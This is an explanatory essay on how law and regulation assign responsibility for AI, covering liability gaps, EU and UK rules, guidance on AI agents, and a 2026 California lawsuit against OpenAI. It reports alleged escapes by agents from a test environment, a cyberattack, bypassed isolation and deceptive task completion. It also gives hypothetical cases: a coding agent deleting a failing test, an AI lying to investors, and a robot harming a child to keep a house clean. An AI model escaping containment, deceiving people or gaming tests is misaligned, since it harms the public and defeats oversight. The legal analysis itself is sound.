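US patent law treats AI as a tool when assigning credit for inventions. Guidance issued by the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025, which replaced guidance from February 2024, describes AI systems as instruments of human inventors, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. Only a human can be an inventor under American law, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). To qualify, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The 2024 guidance had used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person working with AI had contributed enough. The office dropped that use of the test because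 it compares the contributions of several people, and AI isn't a person.

Under patent law, if a model produced the complete idea for a new compound and no human conceived it, the compound has no inventor and there should be no valid patent. Lawmakers can tolerate this gap more easily than a gap in liability, because it leaves no injured person uncompensated. But it gives applicants a reason to exaggerate what the humans did, and an examiner can usually rely only on the applicant's account.

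### When nobody was at fault

The main objection to these rules is the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. On this view, people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns may do things its makers could not foresee and its users could not control, and the machine cannot deserve blame either. So no one is to blame for some harms, and blaming a person anyway makes that person a scapegoat.

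*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, works through a legal version of the argument. The Commission is the official body that recommends changes to the law, though this paper proposes none. The paper describes a "liability gap" as harm for which no person or company is liable. In its main example, a firm sells a household robot that has met every standard and has never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. While cleaning, one of these robots injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or it may have worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the child couldn't make a mess.

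The firm's defence that it could not have foreseen this would be weaker than it looks. In the English law of negligence, the claimant has to show only that harm of this sort was a risk of the activity, not that the exact chain of events was foreseeable, and a very small risk can be enough. A robot moving around the same rooms as a baby is an obvious risk to the baby. The Law Commission says that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected".

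But negligence also requires carelessness. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, it broke no duty, and the family gets nothing. The legal gap seems to lie in this lack of fault. Matthias's argument depends on what people could foresee, but in this case everyone could foresee the general risk and the firm still did nothing wrong.

The Law Commission adds that such gaps also arise without AI. For example, a driver who faints without warning and hits a cyclist may not be liable in negligence. The Commission judges these gaps by whether it is acceptable to leave the loss with the victim, given what liability is for.

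Some gaps in responsibility arise because several organisations could be responsible. The Law Commission describes a hospital that uses a diagnostic system built by a contractor on another company's general model, with training data prepared by a fourth firm. The hospital could stop using the system at any time but had little influence on its design. The data firm may have greatly influenced the system's behaviour but has no contact with patients. It is unclear what duty each of these firms owes the patient, although English courts have handled long supply chains since a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Even a patient with a good case may need expensive experts to explain the system's output, and the developers may refuse to disclose technical details on the grounds that they are trade secrets.

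### Making someone pay without fault

The standard response to the responsibility gap is strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Someone pays because of the position they hold, such as owner, operator or manufacturer, however careful they were.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on liability for harm caused by AI. Operators, defined as those who control a risk connected with an AI system and benefit from running it, would have to pay for harm caused by high-risk systems even if they had done nothing wrong, up to 2 million euros for death or injury. They would have to carry insurance, and only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control, would excuse them. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they could prove that they had taken due care. Parliament accepted that an AI-driven process could be autonomous,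 but neither group could avoid liability by arguing that such a process had caused the harm.

Three years after asking the Commission to study electronic persons, Parliament found it unnecessary to give AI legal personality. It reasoned that harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Nevejans and the other critics of electronic persons had made a similar argument.

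The Commission instead revised the EU's rules on defective products. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, to products sold after 9 December 2026. The law firm Freshfields notes that the directive covers standalone software and in certain cases lets courts presume a defect or its causal link to the damage, which the manufacturer must then disprove. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

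This reverses the responsibility gap argument, because the unpredictability that had excused the manufacturer now counts against it. In the Law Commission's example, the infant's family would no longer have to show that the firm was careless. People are entitled to expect that a cleaning robot won't injure a child. If the reason for the injury is too technical to establish, the court can presume what the family can't prove, so the family would very probably win.

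The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The Lisbon traveller lost only money and so has no claim. The insurance company whose coding agent deleted a test has none either, because it is a company. Manufacturers also keep a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict it. This defence could revive some of the argument about foreseeability.

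The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 covered claims outside product liability. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to meet. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could presume that the breach had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

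Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the grounds, along with negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office blames the company rather than the software, and also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

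### Autonomous in fact, a thing in law

English lawyers have been more confident than the Law Commission that existing law is adequate. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues opinions on how English law applies to new technology, had six barristers draft *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The final version appeared in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can largely deal with such harm without a special regime for AI.

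The taskforce's consultation draft treats AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. The draft uses "autonomous" to mean that AI's outputs relate unpredictably to its inputs, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control over what it produces. This is a stronger description of autonomy than any in the EU's AI Act. But the draft also separates autonomy from responsibility more clearly than most texts do. It starts from the premise, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, that AI has no legal personality and so cannot be responsible, while people and businesses can.

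The taskforce found that a business can't escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information. However, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. That leaves a gap in responsibility close to the one Matthias's argument predicts, though the business that used the model may still have to pay. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version of the taskforce's statement also discusses non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. Presumably, giving the work to software would not discharge them either. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones by the same taskforce.

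Strict liability and flexible judges can settle who pays, but they don't help where the law requires a guilty mind. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system has learned that false statements about the company's products bring in more money, so it makes them. In Britain it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce people to invest. No employee knew about the false statements. To have been reckless, the company must have been aware of the risk and taken it unreasonably, which is hard to prove if careful testing had found no problem. The software can't commit the offence because it isn't a legal person, so perhaps no one committed it.

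Treating AI as a tool doesn't resolve this example, because it assumes that a person is always responsible. A legislature could make it an offence to let AI write to investors unsupervised. That may be good enough, but it would punish carelessness, and no one would be held responsible for the fraud itself.

### Closing off excuses

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI from being blamed in place of the people or companies responsible. Under a 2024 Utah law, a company that breaks consumer protection rules cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". Generative AI is the grammatical subject of both verbs, but the company is still liable.

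California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's definition of AI follows the OECD's 2023 wording, including its reference to varying levels of autonomy. The law's practical effect may be modest, because defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

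Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 also barred legal personality for AI. Both listed AI alongside animals and features of the natural environment, so their legislators seem to have been at least as concerned about nature as about AI. The Law Commission points out that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have legal personality, which legal systems create and can give to anything they choose.

The Law Commission thinks it is worth reconsidering whether AI systems should have legal personality, even though nothing came of the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion. It notes that a legal person could fill the liability gaps, that developers might innovate more if they were shielded from liability, and that a system able to incur liability might have an incentive to behave safely. However, developers could use such systems as "liability shields", and it would be complicated to let an AI system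 hold enough money to make a claim against it worth bringing.

The argument about filling gaps is open to the old objection to electronic persons, that whoever funded one could pay the victims directly. The argument from incentives is newer and more interesting, because it treats AI as something that might respond to the law. That argument needs evidence that the threat of liability changes what a model does, and the Law Commission offers none. The Commission says it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality. It considers a spam filter clearly not advanced enough, but leaves open what to do about AI agents.

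### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its agents had escaped a test environment that July and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The suit is an unusually clear case of a government describing AI as an agent to hold a company responsible. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that agents "launched a cyberattack" and, in the next sentence, calls it "OpenAI's attack". State lawyers write that hundreds of autonomous agents acted together and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable".

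The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with calling the attack foreseeable, by the same reasoning as in the Law Commission's robot example, because nobody had to predict that these agents would attack this platform on this day. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack and often took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, tested them with safeguards removed in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. The case against the company becomes stronger the more dangerous and independent the agents appear.

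Foreseeability is also one of the issues that Assembly Bill 316 leaves open to defendants, so it makes sense for the state to argue it on the first page, but the suit does not depend on it entirely. The two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues in part that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could succeed even if a court decided that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Neither ground requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, which a prosecution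 for hacking normally would.

Bonta put the principle more bluntly at a press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Other states had taken the same position in August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a model allegedly gained unauthorised access to several networks, and a coalition of attorneys general attributes this to OpenAI's failure to test and deploy its technology responsibly.

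No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and Xinhua reports that the company promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

California wants civil penalties of up to 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the nuisance. The orders may matter most, because to write one a judge would have to go beyond finding OpenAI responsible and decide what counts as adequate containment and monitoring of AI agents. That would require learning how the agents behave and what stops them. Human oversight may not be a simple answer. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the testing organisation METR and others have told Congress that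 many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

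## Guidance and standards on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Regulators and intergovernmental bodies had begun to write about how to control AI agents well before California sued OpenAI. The European Commission holds that the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents and has written guidelines on how the rules apply, while Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the UK's data protection regulator wrote separate documents about agents. None of this guidance is legally binding, and all of it leaves people and organisations responsible for what agents do.

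The two approaches are closer than they sound, because the Commission has had to write new instructions for agents, and IMDA thinks the older principles of transparency, accountability and fairness still apply but need translating into practice.

### Agents under the AI Act

The European Commission sets out the basic EU position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act help desk's website. The answer is undated, but its current wording was probably written between May and August 2026, because it gives deadlines that EU institutions agreed in May and refers to August as a future date.

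The Commission starts from the widely shared view that an AI agent must be able to take in information from its environment, process it, and carry out actions that may affect that environment, such as calling a function in another program. This is close to Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Such an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model. It usually also has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission says "typically" because the law doesn't define "AI agent" and people use the term for different kinds of software. It concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

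That is a modest claim, since the same definitions also cover a spam filter. The answer's list of the rules that matter most for agents is more informative. Some of these rules, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, apply to any AI. Others place extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission puts it in that class. If it does, the provider must consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when managing risk. So agent-like behaviour can already be a reason for more regulation under the Act, even though the Act has no category for agents. The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

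The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Enzai, an AI governance company, quotes the draft as extending this to "complex, interconnected setups like agentic AI systems" if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

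Suppose a vendor sells an employer three agents. One collects job applications, another scores them, and a third writes to the rejected candidates. The third would be only an email writer if assessed alone, but together the three filter job applications, which is generally a high-risk use. The vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting the work. Classification depends on the agents' intended purpose, so the same three arranged to compare hotels would generally not be high-risk, however independently they worked.

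Human supervision doesn't change the classification either. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that a person who checks the output can't alter the provider's intended purpose for the system. The system therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection, because doing so only fulfils one of the duties attached to high-risk systems.

Many agents have no narrow purpose, and a rule in the draft affects them without mentioning them. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will regard those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product sorting CVs. The EU has postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2027.

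The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

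Article 50 itself requires only disclosure that the system is AI. The Commission added the duty to name the person behind the agent, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the article doesn't support that duty. The addition is still sensible, because it treats the software as an agent in the legal sense, someone acting for a principal, and gives the other party someone to hold to the agreement.

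If the Lisbon agent emailed the hotel's receptionist, it would have to disclose that it was an AI system acting for the traveller. The duty would not apply if it only exchanged data with the hotel's booking agent and nobody was meant to read the exchange. The duty falls on the company that supplied the Lisbon agent, not on the traveller.

A company can't know in advance every time its agent will interact with a person, so the European Commission wants it to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with someone. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at important moments, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, including when it has relied on another AI system's output.

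These guidelines separate coding agents from spam filters, which none of the definitions written between 2018 and 2024 did. The Commission lists coding agents among the systems that interact directly with people, and spam filters and code auto-completion among those that don't. The test is whether the system and a person can respond to each other, regardless of how independent the system is. The guidelines therefore count a companion chatbot that can only talk as interacting directly with people, but not an assembly robot working alone in a closed factory.

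The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the text of these guidelines but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. It stated that the guidelines would apply only from then, though this did not delay the duties themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) treats the July text as final and highlights its wording on agents as one of the points on scope.

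### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the ministry's announcement, describes it as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and called it apparently the only formal framework that explicitly addresses agentic AI. That claim is too broad, because the government of New South Wales had issued guidance on using and deploying AI agents in October 2025 (Osmond and Jego, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). The ministry's narrower claim about businesses may still be right.

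IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines agentic AI as AI that can "plan across multiple steps" towards a given objective, using AI agents. It says there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that agents commonly plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a "user-defined goal". The goal here comes from a person, as it did in the OECD's definition until 2023.

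IMDA's most useful idea is to separate what an agent may do from how much it decides. It calls the range of permitted actions the "action-space". This depends mainly on the agent's tools: whether it can reach only a sealed test area, the company's own systems or outside services, and whether it can change data or only read them. Autonomy, in IMDA's usage, is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act towards its goal. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has little of it, and one told to use its own judgement has more. Autonomy also depends on human involvement, for which IMDA describes four arrangements:

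- The agent proposes, and a person directs and approves every step.
- The agent and the person work together. The agent asks before significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- The agent works alone and asks only at critical steps or after failures, for example before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
- The agent asks for no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

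An organisation can vary the two properties independently. A research assistant that chooses its own steps but can only read public web pages is unpredictable but fairly harmless. A payments program with access to the company's bank account could do a lot of damage, even if it follows a fixed script and is predictable. IMDA accordingly sorts risk factors by whether they affect the size of the harm, such as access to sensitive data or the ability to take irreversible actions, or its likelihood, such as autonomy and the complexity of the task. Exposure to outside systems affects both, because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

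The framework recommends that organisations give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and be able to take it offline if it malfunctions. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should record who delegated what to it. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. Organisations should test agents, release them gradually and keep monitoring them. They should also tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and IMDA's examples include sending messages, making payments and permanently deleting data.

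Under these recommendations, the traveller in the Lisbon example would have woken to a request to approve a payment and might have noticed the wrong dates. The coding agent that deleted a failing test would be harder to catch. Programmers normally keep old versions of their code, so the deletion was easy to reverse and might not have needed approval. Catching it would depend on a different IMDA safeguard, automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, and somebody would have had to decide beforehand that deleting a test was unusual.

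IMDA admits that people can't continuously oversee large numbers of agents, and warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well before. It therefore wants requests for approval to be short and clear, and suggests that organisations could use agents to monitor other agents. This is realistic, but it makes human control indirect, because the people in charge then depend on one AI system to report on another.

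The framework describes AI as both an agent and a tool. IMDA calls the language model the agent's "brain", but also writes that "fundamentally, agents are software systems built on LLMs" (large language models) and that their risks are familiar. It uses the agent framing to identify risks and the tool framing to assign accountability. According to *Agentic AI*, on the law blog Inside Global Tech, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 with feedback from more than 60 organisations and kept the four-part structure.

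### Data protection regulators

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published a report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026, two weeks before Singapore's launch. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the report follows from a promise in the ICO's June 2025 strategy to examine the subject with industry. Slaughter and May, another law firm, stresses that the report is not formal guidance. The firm also gives the ICO's suggested definition: a system that combines large language models with other tools and can probably work with various inputs, plan, reason, take actions and learn.

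The ICO does not propose new law. Organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any agentic AI they develop, deploy or build into their systems. But it lists ways agents make compliance harder. Data protection law requires an organisation to specify why it is using personal information and to use no more than it needs. People buy an agent partly to avoid specifying every step, which tempts organisations to define its purpose too broadly. A personal assistant that reads someone's email to find travel dates may also infer from a hospital appointment that the person is ill, and health information is among the kinds the law protects most strictly. When several companies supply parts of the agent, it may also be unclear which of them decides how the data are used and which only processes them for another.

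One of the ICO's main findings is that the design of an agentic system affects how the law applies to it. The ICO says the data and tools the system can reach "really matter", as does whether anyone can monitor or stop it. It also sees possible benefits, such as agents that help people manage their privacy. It plans to update its guidance on automated decisions. Because nobody knows how widely organisations will adopt agents, it also sketched four scenarios for the next two to five years.

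Inside Global Tech reports that France's CNIL has published a note on agentic AI, linked to its work with the other G7 data protection authorities, and that Spain's AEPD has also commented on the subject. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as an autonomous system for complex, overarching goals that can reason, plan, use outside tools and keep a lasting memory. Osmond and Jego quote its warning that such a system might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". The ICO is worried about organisations setting a purpose too broadly, while the EDPS warns about the system changing the purpose. The concerns are similar, but the ICO's version makes it clearer what an organisation should do.

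### One agent or several

The EDPS distinguishes an AI agent from agentic AI, a term it uses for a system that coordinates several communicating agents. The OECD uses the term in the same way, and its working paper of February 2026 is the most careful official attempt to clarify the vocabulary.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, developed by an expert group on agentic AI, collects the features that existing definitions mention most often, compares how sources describe them, and maps them onto the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, pursue particular goals with the help of tools, and adapt when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI "generally refers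 to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems break a task into parts, delegate them, and work for longer, in less predictable settings and with minimal supervision.

Most of the OECD's description of an agent has an obvious counterpart in the 2023 definition. What the agent perceives is the system's input, its goals are objectives, and its actions are outputs that influence an environment. Autonomy appears in both. "Adapt" is harder to match, because adaptiveness in the 2023 definition means that a system changes after its release, for instance by continuing to learn. An agent can adapt to a cancelled flight by searching for another one without changing itself. Nothing in the 2023 definition corresponds closely to using tools, dividing up a task or working for days, which are the features that distinguish an agent from a spam filter.

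The OECD's summary also calls agentic AI a "socio-technical paradigm", meaning that its value comes from interacting with people, institutions and other agents as well as from acting alone. Testing one agent by itself may therefore not reveal how a group of them behaves.

Other official texts use the terms differently. The quotations from the EDPS, the Commission's 2025 report, New Zealand and New South Wales come from Osmond and Jego's survey.

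| Text | What it describes | Several agents needed? |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, guidance for businesses, July 2025 | Agentic AI that performs tasks "by designing its workflow and using available tools" | No |
| New South Wales, October 2025 | An AI agent that "identifies tasks to achieve a goal, makes decisions, acts" and adapts | No |
| European Commission, report on the European agentic AI landscape, 2025 | Agentic AI as "a multi-agent system" with a subtask for each agent | Yes |
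| EDPS | Agentic AI as the coordinator of several agents | Yes |
| ICO, January 2026 | Agentic AI that combines language models with other tools | No |
| IMDA, January 2026 | Agentic AI that plans over several steps using agents | No, though common |
| OECD, February 2026 | Agentic AI as several coordinated agents working over long periods | Generally |

The disagreement does no harm while these texts are only descriptive, but it would matter if a legislator copied one of their definitions. A law on "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense could exclude a single coding agent with full access to a bank's software but include three agents that summarise one another's meeting notes. One European Commission report had already taken a position, but the Commission has since avoided doing so, saying that the relation between the two terms "is still evolving".

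### Osmond and Jego's survey

Marcel Osmond, a law researcher in London, and Thomas Jego, an engineering researcher in Paris, argue that official definitions get agents wrong in consistent ways. In a survey dated 31 March 2026, they looked for technical errors in eleven frameworks by comparing each with the published documentation of six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta). They also wrote their own definition from the points the developers agree on.

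The sample is weaker than its size implies, because only five of the eleven texts are official documents that define agentic AI. One of the others is an academic working paper on AI that follows treaties, and another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The remaining four, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework, don't define agentic AI, as Osmond and Jego acknowledge. For Singapore, they used the general AI framework of 2020, although IMDA had published its framework for agents two months earlier.

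Osmond and Jego sort the errors into four categories. They consider anthropomorphism, or describing software in human terms, the most common. Official texts describe agents as reasoning, deciding and weighing trade-offs, although a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Osmond and Jego fear that regulators will try to govern deliberation that does not happen and neglect an agent's actual limits, which are its permissions, its instructions and the isolation of its environment.

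Osmond and Jego are right about where regulators should look, but describing AI in human terms doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from looking there. IMDA calls the model a brain and also spends pages on permissions. Osmond and Jego accuse the ICO of obscuring developers' choices about tools and data access, but the importance of those choices was one of the ICO's key findings. They cite a law firm's summary and a blog post for the ICO's views, and may have missed this. Their own definition also has agents "perceiving context" and "planning". Human and technical descriptions can both be accurate, just as a chess program can be accurately described as doing arithmetic and as looking for a way to save its queen.

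The paper also goes too far in saying that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Permissions can block an action, but a prompt is only text, and a model may not follow it. The paper makes the same point when it criticises the working paper on treaties, dismissing a model's own reasoning about the law as "merely advanced prompt engineering" and no real constraint.

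Their best criticism is of what they call architectural conflation, the confusion between agentic AI and systems with several agents. The number of agents is a poor guide to risk, because a single model that can run code and change a live database can do more harm than a group of models that only exchange messages. The criticism applies to the EDPS and to the Commission's 2025 report, and also to the OECD paper, which they did not examine.

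Osmond and Jego also object to texts that describe agents as learning and remembering. In most agents now in use, the model's internal numbers stay fixed after release. Their apparent memory is stored text that other software retrieves and adds to the model's input. This correction is useful because it gives auditors a reason to inspect the stored text. But they conclude that a regulator who demanded a fresh assessment would be reassessing a system that "has not changed at all". This contradicts their main argument, that an agent is more than its model. If the Lisbon agent stores a note that its user never minds a non-refundable room, it will book differently next time. IMDA also lists the planting of false memories among the common security threats to agents.

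The survey attributes these errors mainly to drafting without computer scientists, but it gives no evidence of who drafted the documents. The OECD's 2023 definition fits this explanation poorly, because at least one analyst credits the reasoning behind it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The survey also quotes Google Cloud, which describes agentic AI in terms of "autonomous decision-making and action" by systems that can "set goals, plan, and execute tasks". The Commission's 2025 report uses the same phrases, yet Osmond and Jego treat Google's page as technical evidence and the Commission's report as a misunderstanding. It seems more likely that officials copied the words from a developer, and Osmond and Jego recognise elsewhere that industry's vocabulary spreads in this way.

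### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

The remaining category conflicts with the idea of "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase used in the AI Act and the American framework of 2023. Osmond and Jego call this idea a fallacy. They argue that an agent's architecture makes it different in kind from an ordinary language model.

A language model used alone takes in text, produces text, and stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop. The model writes text, and the surrounding software executes it as a command and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A model without this loop is not an agent even when nobody is supervising it, because it can draft a letter to a landlord but can't send it.

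The official phrase "levels of autonomy" has a real weakness because it puts a credit-scoring program and a coding agent on one scale, as if they differed only in how much supervision they have. A regulator trying to identify an agent would learn more by asking whether the system has a loop and tools.

However, agents with identical loops can still differ greatly in how much supervision and permission they have. One version of the Lisbon agent might ask before every click, another only before paying, and a third never. One might have a limit of 600 euros and another access to the whole bank account. These differences largely determine how much can go wrong, and IMDA measures them with its two scales.

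Osmond and Jego can't avoid differences of degree either. Their definition requires "minimal human intervention", and "minimal" describes an amount. They write of "highly agentic" systems and worry that regulators will overlook "Level 3" agents. At one point they define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's text and the execution of a command. A developer can remove that step for some commands and keep it for others, so autonomy can be partial even under this definition.

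The claim works better as a threshold than as a replacement for levels. The loop and the tools determine whether a system is an agent, but how closely to regulate it depends on its permissions and supervision. The OECD suggests that future classifications sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, which would allow for this approach. The European Commission already lists autonomy and tool use as separate factors when it considers whether a model poses systemic risk.

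Levels have a practical weakness that the survey doesn't discuss. They describe how an organisation has set up an agent, but staff may not behave as the set-up assumes. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day and a tired employee always clicks yes, the agent would still count as supervised on IMDA's scale. This is presumably why IMDA wants organisations to audit approvals as well as require them.

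## What parliaments have said about AI since 2018

Members of parliament describe AI more loosely than regulators do, because a speech or a committee report binds nobody. Their words are much better evidence of what politicians were willing to say in public at a given date than of what the law then did. In Britain, for example, the government told Parliament in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, no dedicated bill had appeared, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

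### The House of Lords in 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in 2018, fourteen months after the European Parliament's vote on electronic persons. The committee had read 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses. It wrote in its summary that "AI is a tool which is already deeply embedded in our lives". In the next sentence it warned against building the prejudices of the past into automated systems, so the danger it had in mind came from the people who make the tool.

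The Lords committee took its definition of AI from a government white paper on industry. It covers technologies that can "perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating. The committee added only that today's systems can usually learn or adapt. The definition includes neither goals nor autonomy, whereas the European Commission's, published in the same month as the committee's report, includes both. The committee also limited itself to narrow AI, meaning systems that do specific tasks. It considered many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality", and thought the real risks far more mundane than superintelligent machines.

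The peers were less strict in their everyday language. They began with an imaginary day in which a car senses that its driver is agitated and picks relaxing music, and a house decides that its owners are asleep and starts the washing machine. A customer phones the bank and finds out that Sarah, who answers, is software. The customer is a little unnerved but doesn't much mind.

The witnesses disagreed about liability. Chris Reed, a law professor, told the committee that "you never apply law to technology", only to people and how they use it, so a court will always find someone responsible. Karen Yeung, another law professor, replied in effect that negligence depends on a chain of causation, which breaks if nobody could reasonably foresee an algorithm's behaviour. Dyson's witness couldn't imagine a Dyson product falling outside existing law, while Fujitsu's wanted new definitions of liability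 "very soon". The committee described the European Parliament's idea of a legal status for robots without supporting or opposing it. It concluded that nobody knew whether existing law was enough, particularly for an algorithm that "learns and evolves of its own accord", and asked the Law Commission to find out. The Law Commission published its discussion paper on AI seven years later.

In its chapter on weapons, the committee compared the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system with those of eight other governments. In 2017 the ministry defined such a system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and classed machines that follow predefined rules as merely automated. This allowed the ministry to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated,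 it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. All eight foreign definitions concerned how much people supervise the weapon, and none required it to understand anything. The peers thought the British wording might even imply some sentience. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the open letter against electronic persons that spring, told them the ministry's threshold was so high that it was effectively meaningless. He added that arms manufacturers emphasise their products' autonomy in marketing but play it down before the United Nations.

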